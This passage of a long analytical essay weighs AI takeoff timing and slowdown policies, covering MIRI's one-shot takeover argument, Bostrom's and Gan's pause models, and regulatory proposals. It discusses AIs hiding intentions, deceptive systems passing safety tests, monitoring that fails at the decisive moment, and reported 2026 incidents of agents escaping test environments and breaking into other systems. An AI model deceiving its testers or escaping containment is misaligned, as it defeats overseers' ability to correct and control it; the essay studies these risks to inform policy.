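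The commenter's view is close to Karl's. However, Karl thinks a slow takeoff does little for safety research, while the commenter counted iteration as a benefit but expected race pressure to outweigh it. Another reader of Altman's essay also thought that a long timeline with a fast takeoff had the best chance of going well, despite accepting several points in favour of hurrying, including less overhang, fewer competitors and the lives of people too old to see a later AGI.

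Soares differs from both of them. When Altman's draft said that a slower takeoff was easier to make safe, Soares replied that this sounded nice in principle, but the only plan he had heard for getting one was to keep releasing systems and hope to learn something. He expected sharp changes that had almost nothing to do with whether a company released its models gradually. In the model, this amounts to rejecting the link. If he is right, a company that hurries would lose years of research and gain nothing in return.

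He also thought developers could learn a lot without releasing anything, by studying how their existing models work internally. He believed that if capabilities had stopped advancing when he wrote, alignment research would still have needed many years to catch up. He expected everyone to die if it stayed that far behind.

Altman's draft said that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation with one shot to get it right. Soares objected that it wouldn't, and the published version says "minimize". Altman also added a sentence saying that safety progress has to speed up relative to capability progress. Soares was not satisfied, because he thought Altman had reworded the essay to fit more people's views, sometimes including Soares's own, without changing how likely Altman considered each view to be. The two men could therefore endorse many of the same sentences and still want OpenAI to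 do opposite things.

### Is there only one shot, even in a slow takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Their reason is that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could.

The book's online resources, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compare giving an AI the chance to take over to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But people in the town are watching and can still refuse him the job, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind, or make it believe that it has a chance to take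 over. Both methods would rely on a theory of how minds work, and the first real test of that theory would come when the AI could actually take over.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* says this argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The post answers Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which said that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one shot. The post agrees that going slowly helps and that studying weaker systems will probably improve alignment methods, but says this doesn't provide a second shot. Similarly, if astronomers discovered an asteroid too late for more than one attempt to deflect it, engineers' experience with spacecraft would help but wouldn't give them another attempt. The post also points out that the AIs in the book's main story can't improve themselves much until after they have defeated humanity.

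In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that some of her wording had been too extreme. She still thought the book's story made sense only if the first AGI was radically different from the systems before it.

An alignment researcher made a more detailed case against the one-shot argument in the discussion of the *non-review*. The researcher expected many Bobs, each doing a slightly bigger job than the last, from coding assistant to junior employee to manager and perhaps mayor. For the catastrophe to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected increasingly large failures along the way, and thought that if people lost control, it would be because they had "many shots and missed them all". The researcher also argued that if superintelligence needs methods very different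 from today's, that is a reason to expect longer timelines and worry less about current systems.

Someone replied that developers may well catch many schemes and improve their monitoring each time. But the improved monitoring gets its first full test only when an AI can take over, and if it fails then, nobody can improve it again. Another participant thought this argument was too abstract to settle anything, because new conditions are dangerous only if they differ in a way that matters. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

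That last point seems right. There can be both a long series of useful failures and a final test that nobody can repeat. People disagree about how much danger remains at that test after they have learned all they can from the failures. In the formula, enough safety work during takeoff removes practically all the technical hazard. Representing Yudkowsky and Soares's view requires another term, K, for danger that experience with weaker systems doesn't reduce. If K is 2 and Ruth's other numbers stay the same, the risk on a short timeline is high either way, at 95% with a fast takeoff and 91% with a slow one.

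Those figures resemble the published view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Soares. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. It argues that many problems in aligning superintelligence don't appear naturally in weaker systems. With a large K, the choice among the four combinations matters much less than whether anyone builds superintelligence before there is a much better theory of alignment. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt and show little interest in which takeoff speed is best.

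A critic of MIRI's statement thought it did rely on a very fast takeoff in practice, and that MIRI could more easily have defended the weaker conclusion that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. A reviewer for Lawfare likewise called the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system. If people have several years with AI that is nearly as capable as they are, they might use it to reduce K as well. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this requires AI that people can already trust. Soares raised a similar objection to OpenAI's alignment plan, which he thought would fail unless the early systems were already very well aligned.

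### Misuse and other catastrophes

The formula covers only accidents, but the commenter also thought that shorter timelines would reduce misuse. One possible reason is that training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so few organisations can do it and governments can easily identify them. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more people will be able to build a dangerous system without anyone noticing. Someone replying to Hadshar and Lintz suggested another reason, which is that if AGI comes soon, robots won't yet be in every home or AI throughout the armed forces.

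A small effect of this kind can change Ruth's mind. Suppose takeoff is slow whenever it starts, so the length of the timeline doesn't affect its speed. Ruth then slightly prefers the long timeline, where she puts the risk at 28%, compared with 32% on the short one. If each year of waiting adds just 0.005 to the hazard from misuse, the advantage of waiting twelve more years disappears. For Karl, who thinks early safety work is worth much more than she does, each year would have to add about 0.045 to cancel the advantage.

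The same calculation applies to dangers unrelated to AI. One reader of *Are short timelines actually bad?* pointed out that if human-level AI would end other threats, such as engineered pandemics, then every year without it carries some risk that it would have prevented. The reader supported slowing AI down because they thought these threats were much smaller than the danger from hurrying. A high enough estimate of the biological risk would have led the same person to favour acceleration.

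It isn't clear that the risk of misuse favours short timelines, because waiting also gives people time to secure computer networks and prepare for pandemics. Takeoff speed matters too, since a slow takeoff lets powerful models spread to more people before it ends. Hadshar and Lintz accept this as a drawback of the path they describe. However, one speaker in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* argues that the gradual spread of weak models is useful because defences can grow along with the threat, and that widespread access would be much harder to deal with if it first came when models were already very strong. The other speaker, Ajeya Cotra, points out that this assumes defenders will keep up with attackers if both have better AI. That may be true of software, which companies can patch in a day, but not of pathogens.

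Soares considered accidents far more dangerous than misuse, so none of this would change his answer much. But he strongly objected to Altman's aim of sharing access to AGI widely, at least in the early years, and compared it to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household".

### Shorter than what?

Ruth and Karl were choosing between 3 years and 15. With other dates, the same beliefs can lead to different advice.

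With Karl's numbers and a fast takeoff, cutting the timeline from 30 years to 20 raises the risk from 15% to 22%, and cutting it from four years to two raises it from 64% to 71%. Two years near the start of safety research matter about as much to him as ten years much later, because each year in the model removes a share of the remaining hazard.

In December 2026, with some forecasters expecting takeoff in 2027, a more realistic choice is between timelines of one year and three years. If hurrying still leads to a four-year takeoff and waiting to a six-month one, the case for hurrying becomes much more robust. Ruth now prefers the short timeline because she puts the accident risk at 33%, compared with 66% for the long one. She still prefers it if she adopts Karl's view of early safety work or his view of later safety work. Only his view of race pressure makes her indifferent, with a 70% risk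 either way.

But it was already a strong assumption that a twelve-year wait would shorten takeoff from four years to six months, and now a two-year wait has to have the same effect. A smaller effect would still be enough for Ruth, who would give up the two years if waiting shortened a four-year takeoff by more than about three months. Karl would gladly accept a takeoff three months shorter in return for the two years.

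## At what point would slowing down reduce risk most?

Whether slowing down helps may depend on when it happens, as a commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* argued. Suppose a company can let its rivals gain one year on it. It could use that year now, while people still direct most AI research, just after AI has taken over that research, or once it has a finished superhuman system and only has to decide whether to release it. Ruth and Karl's formula can't help the company choose, because it treats every year of takeoff alike.

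### Move quickly, then pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favours a pause near the end of development. Before anyone has built AGI, he argues, safety researchers make moderate progress because they have only theory and weaker systems to work with. Once the system is ready but not yet widely deployed, they can study it directly, test it while slowly raising its abilities, and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, the easier problems would run out, and progress would fall back to roughly its old pace for several years before becoming very slow.

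Bostrom tries several sets of rates at which safety work might reduce risk. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system is ready, and that safety work then cuts the remaining risk at a yearly rate of 90% for three months, 50% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 1% from then on.

| Length of pause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 3 months | 11% |
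| 15 months | 5.6% |
| 6 years 3 months | 3.3% |
| 16 years 3 months | 3.0% |

The first 15 months remove more than 14 percentage points of risk, and the next 15 years remove fewer than three.

Bostrom wouldn't wait for those last few points, because people die of other causes in the meantime. In his model, about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year until superintelligence arrives and cures disease and ageing. After 15 months in this example, another year of safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by only about half a percentage point, so under his basic rule it is time to launch. In his own scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

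Bostrom also asks what someone should do if they could choose when the system is ready. He concludes that hurrying towards it is often best, even when it is also best to pause afterwards, because a year of work before the system exists improves safety less than a year spent on the system itself. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Altman's preference for a short timeline and a slow takeoff, but Altman wanted developers to learn from systems that the public was already using, while Bostrom's pause comes before wide release.

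A pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In one version of the model, they start by considering seven levels of risk equally likely, from 1% to 99%. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. When they run the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They then do better to choose the launch date based on the results than to fix it in advance.

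Pausing to test systems reduces risk only if dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones. A deceptive system that recognised the tests could pass them all, in which case a longer pause would make researchers more confident without reducing the risk.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom weighs only the interests of people alive today. His launch dates for superintelligence balance the risk of an accident against deaths from disease and old age, so they don't minimise accident risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

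He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he thinks, they could all have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately kills everyone with probability x, it still raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

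When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching now, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If safety work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). This version of the model assumes steady safety progress and counts every year of life equally. It gives these delays:

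| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk left after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 69% |
| **10%** | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long delays are best when the danger is high and safety work is fairly slow, since very fast work makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow work often makes it pointless. But under Bostrom's approach, even the best launch date for people alive today can carry a large accident risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, launching on that date still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies (last column).

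In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reckless. Bostrom's earlier work on the enormous number of people who might live in the far future helped to found longtermism, but here he leaves those people out. Bostrom acknowledges this openly, but Häggström calls the passage where he does so a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom say that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers may treat the results as advice.

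Häggström also thinks the model is wrong about what living people want. He expects that most people wouldn't accept a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

These are good reasons not to use Bostrom's dates as policy. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. But Häggström's criticism is about values and doesn't settle whether safety research is most productive just after the system is ready. If it is, someone who cared only about preventing accidents would pause longer than Bostrom recommends,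 but would still want much of the pause to come just after the system is ready.

### When slowing down adds risk

In the main versions of Bostrom's model, a finished system is harmless until someone launches it. Gan doesn't assume this. In his model, a system can cause a catastrophe while a company is using it internally, and the danger in each month is

hazard = (h + kv) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of operating the current model for a month, k is the step hazard of each unit of ability that developers add, and v is how quickly they add ability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of danger.

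In this model, slowing down is harmful unless people learn something useful in the extra time, because it adds months of state hazard without reducing the total step hazard.

For example, suppose that takeoff consists of five steps, each with a risk of about 10%, and that operating the models adds about 1% a month. The table compares a ten-month takeoff with a 30-month one.

| | 10 months | 30 months |
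|---|---|---|
| **Safety research achieves nothing** | 45% | 55% |
| **Safety research cuts both hazards by 10% a month** | 29% | 18% |

Gan finds the same problem in rules proposed for AI companies. One would limit the share of computing power a company can use for capability research. In his scenario, a limit of 7.7% stretches an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another would let companies use only older models for AI research. It adds 16.8 points, because much of the delay comes late in takeoff, when operating the models is most dangerous.

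The exception is a pause at the very start of takeoff, which can reduce the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this way, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it. But he assumes that a unit of progress is equally dangerous at any speed. If sudden progress is more dangerous, as people who worry about compute overhang believe, the early pause could raise the risk instead.

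### Learn, then replay

Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

Gan's main inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, including that an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk and that a rival would need a year to catch up. In the same example, regulation that limits risk directly could cut the 75% to about 40%. The forecasters describe themselves as highly uncertain and offer the takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example". Gan's results therefore show what follows from these judgements and aren't independent estimates of the danger.

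Gan calls his main policy "learn, then replay". When AI can do all of a company's coding, the company stops capability research for a year and devotes all its computing power to safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so at the end of the year the company has four times as much. It can then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the other seven-eighths to safety research. Every stage arrives exactly a year later than it would have at full speed, and takeoff ends after 30 months.

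How well this works depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan chooses a value that fits the 40% figure. At that value, a month of safety research using 5% of the company's computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger. Returns diminish, so using all the computing power makes research only about 2.7 times as fast.

To keep the final model under the ceiling, researchers have to halve its danger nearly six times. No policy can fulfil both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted value. The "learn, then replay" policy can fulfil them if safety research is at least 69% as productive as that value. At this minimum, which Gan calls the policy's productivity bound, the risk of catastrophe under the policy is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The policy's risk falls to 2% at the fitted value.

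The ceiling alone gives much less protection than these figures suggest. It allows each of three companies a risk of about 1.6% a month, and if the risk stayed at that level for all 30 months, the total would be 77%. "Learn, then replay" does far better because the risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the time.

This leaves customers without AI services until takeoff ends, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator can count on the full fitted productivity, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to 4.1% and leaves a risk of 8%. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling in either case, but a company with no customers for two and a half years might struggle to buy the chips.

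### Why Gan learns early and Bostrom pauses late

Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's full-speed scenario comes in the last three months, so that might look like the best time to pause. But by then a pause means sitting beside a very dangerous model. Gan calculates the value of a short pause as

mA − w

where A is all the hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

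At the start of takeoff, A is large and w is tiny. Pausing for a month and then continuing as before lowers the total risk from 75% to about 72%, or to 68% if the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes a catastrophe more likely. At the very end, just holding the model for a month would carry a risk of more than 40%.

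Learning early also has disadvantages. Researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they discover about weak ones may not apply later. Gan tests both possibilities with a one-year pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety:

| Safety research at the end of takeoff | Safety knowledge that remains useful throughout takeoff | Best time to start the pause | Risk left |
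|---|---|---|---|
| **As productive as at the start** | All of it | Immediately | 15% |
| **Three times as productive** | All of it | Immediately | 15% |
| **As productive as at the start** | Half | Month 2 | 31% |
| **Three times as productive** | Half | Month 9 | 27% |

A much later pause is best only when both disadvantages apply, and even then an immediate pause leaves a risk of 30%, three percentage points more than the later pause. Someone who didn't know which of these four cases was true would therefore add little risk by pausing immediately. But this depends on takeoff being short. If takeoff lasts three years and half the knowledge loses its value, the best time to start the pause moves to month 21.

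Bostrom sees two disadvantages in learning early. He expects researchers to learn fastest from the finished system, and what they learn from an earlier system might not apply to the one they launch. He also assumes that they can usually keep the finished system from doing harm while they study it, but he accepts that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous and that this would favour a shorter pause.

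On that last point, the evidence from 2026 favours Gan. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, so a model can do harm before it is released. But those incidents were limited, and they don't show that the danger of holding a stronger model rises as steeply as Gan assumes. A late pause would be much more attractive if companies could build test environments that reliably contained their strongest systems.

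Gan and Bostrom may disagree partly because they mean different things by "late". Gan's model begins when AI can do all of a company's coding, near the start of takeoff. Bostrom deliberately doesn't define AGI precisely. If he would pause when a system has just become able to do AI research, he and Gan recommend pausing at about the same time, but if he would wait until the system is close to superintelligence, his pause would come near the end of takeoff and Gan's near the start.

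### Slowing American companies during takeoff

The AI Futures Project wants the US government to start slowing companies sharply at roughly the point where Gan's model begins. It says slowing down later in takeoff is even more valuable, because moving too quickly is more dangerous then and the AI can help more with alignment and governance. If the government acts earlier, much of the delay comes before takeoff rather than during it.

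It describes four possible rules. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A second would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. A third would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The project's favourite, if governments can do it well, is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would judge the risk, and a company could move faster if it made its systems safer.

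The forecasters admit that this limit is enormously high by normal standards. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The forecasters also worry that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

Gan tested versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting each rule so that it used a year of delay. The table shows how they changed the chance of catastrophe, with the customer-only pause replaced by one in which companies do safety research:

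| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Minimum shares for customers and safety** | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| **Pause with extra safety research** | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| **Limit on monthly risk** | Falls by up to 74 or rises by up to 24 |
| **Only older models for AI research** | Falls by up to 36 or rises by up to 12 |

Rules that move computing power to safety research early helped under every set of assumptions. A limit on risk can do slightly better, but it mostly slows companies once their models are dangerous, and they may stay at that stage for a long time if safety research is weak. Slowing down late worked better when stronger models were assumed to make safety research more productive, or when the danger was assumed to continue after takeoff. The AI Futures Project believes stronger models will make safety research more productive, so its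 preference for slowing down late is consistent with Gan's results.

The main objection to any American slowdown is that China would carry on. The AI Futures Project replies that China might choose to slow down too, and that much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. If Chinese developers still threatened to overtake American companies, those companies could speed up again. Racing might not protect the lead anyway, since American companies can't yet stop a capable state from stealing their models.

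But this gives the US only about a year, and if companies use it up before takeoff, they won't have it when AI can do most of the research. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends naturally when a competitor catches up. He also notes that nobody is clearly ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

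### A decade-long slowdown with China

An international agreement could buy much more time. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a joint American and Chinese slowdown that both countries can verify, according to Axios' *First look*. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, said development would then take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year. Companies would share everything about their AI except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work.

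This would mostly lengthen takeoff itself, so nobody would have to choose between learning at the start and pausing near the end. But in Gan's terms, ten years is also a very long time to operate dangerous systems. The plan depends on keeping models weak enough, or well enough protected, that the extra years do more good than harm.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on a joint regime with China, because American officials in the scenario won't slow down while they expect China to continue. The politics are difficult, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably wouldn't listen. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have criticised the plan because they reject its view of the danger.

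Even a successful agreement could later collapse, and a compute overhang could then make takeoff very fast. To prevent this, the plan includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A small group could also discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn, so that it wouldn't need a large data centre that inspectors could find. The plan also tries to slow research on algorithms, but that is harder to monitor than chips.

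Bostrom fears the opposite, that the agreement would last too long. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent or give somebody totalitarian power. He thinks a more modest deal might work if American and Chinese companies were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

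### Slowing down now, or preparing to

Amodei called for an earlier slowdown in September 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

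According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026), Amodei wanted companies to have more time to align and protect each model, and suggested a possible "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself. He didn't ask them to stop training. Gan's results support an early slowdown of this kind if developers use the extra time for useful safety research.

However, the plan may not produce the time. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. This could reveal problems, but it doesn't slow development. The parts of the plan that would slow it require cooperation between companies, possibly exemptions from American competition law, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) notes that Amodei wants governments to take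 the difficulty of verification seriously. Negotiating this could easily take longer than the six to 12 months in his warning.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation in the short term and build the ability to regulate competently if it becomes clear that they need to. They think some safety measures would barely affect innovation. This approach would let governments slow AI development later, but it relies on them recognising the need in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

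Acting early also carries a political risk. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. The AI Futures Project expects early action to set a useful precedent and teach regulators how to slow AI development. Its members disagree about whether to slow companies sharply today, but all support a moderate trial, such as requiring companies to spend 5–20% of their computing power on safety research. Such a trial would use up little of the American lead, and regulators could learn how to check companies' claims before they had to rely on them.
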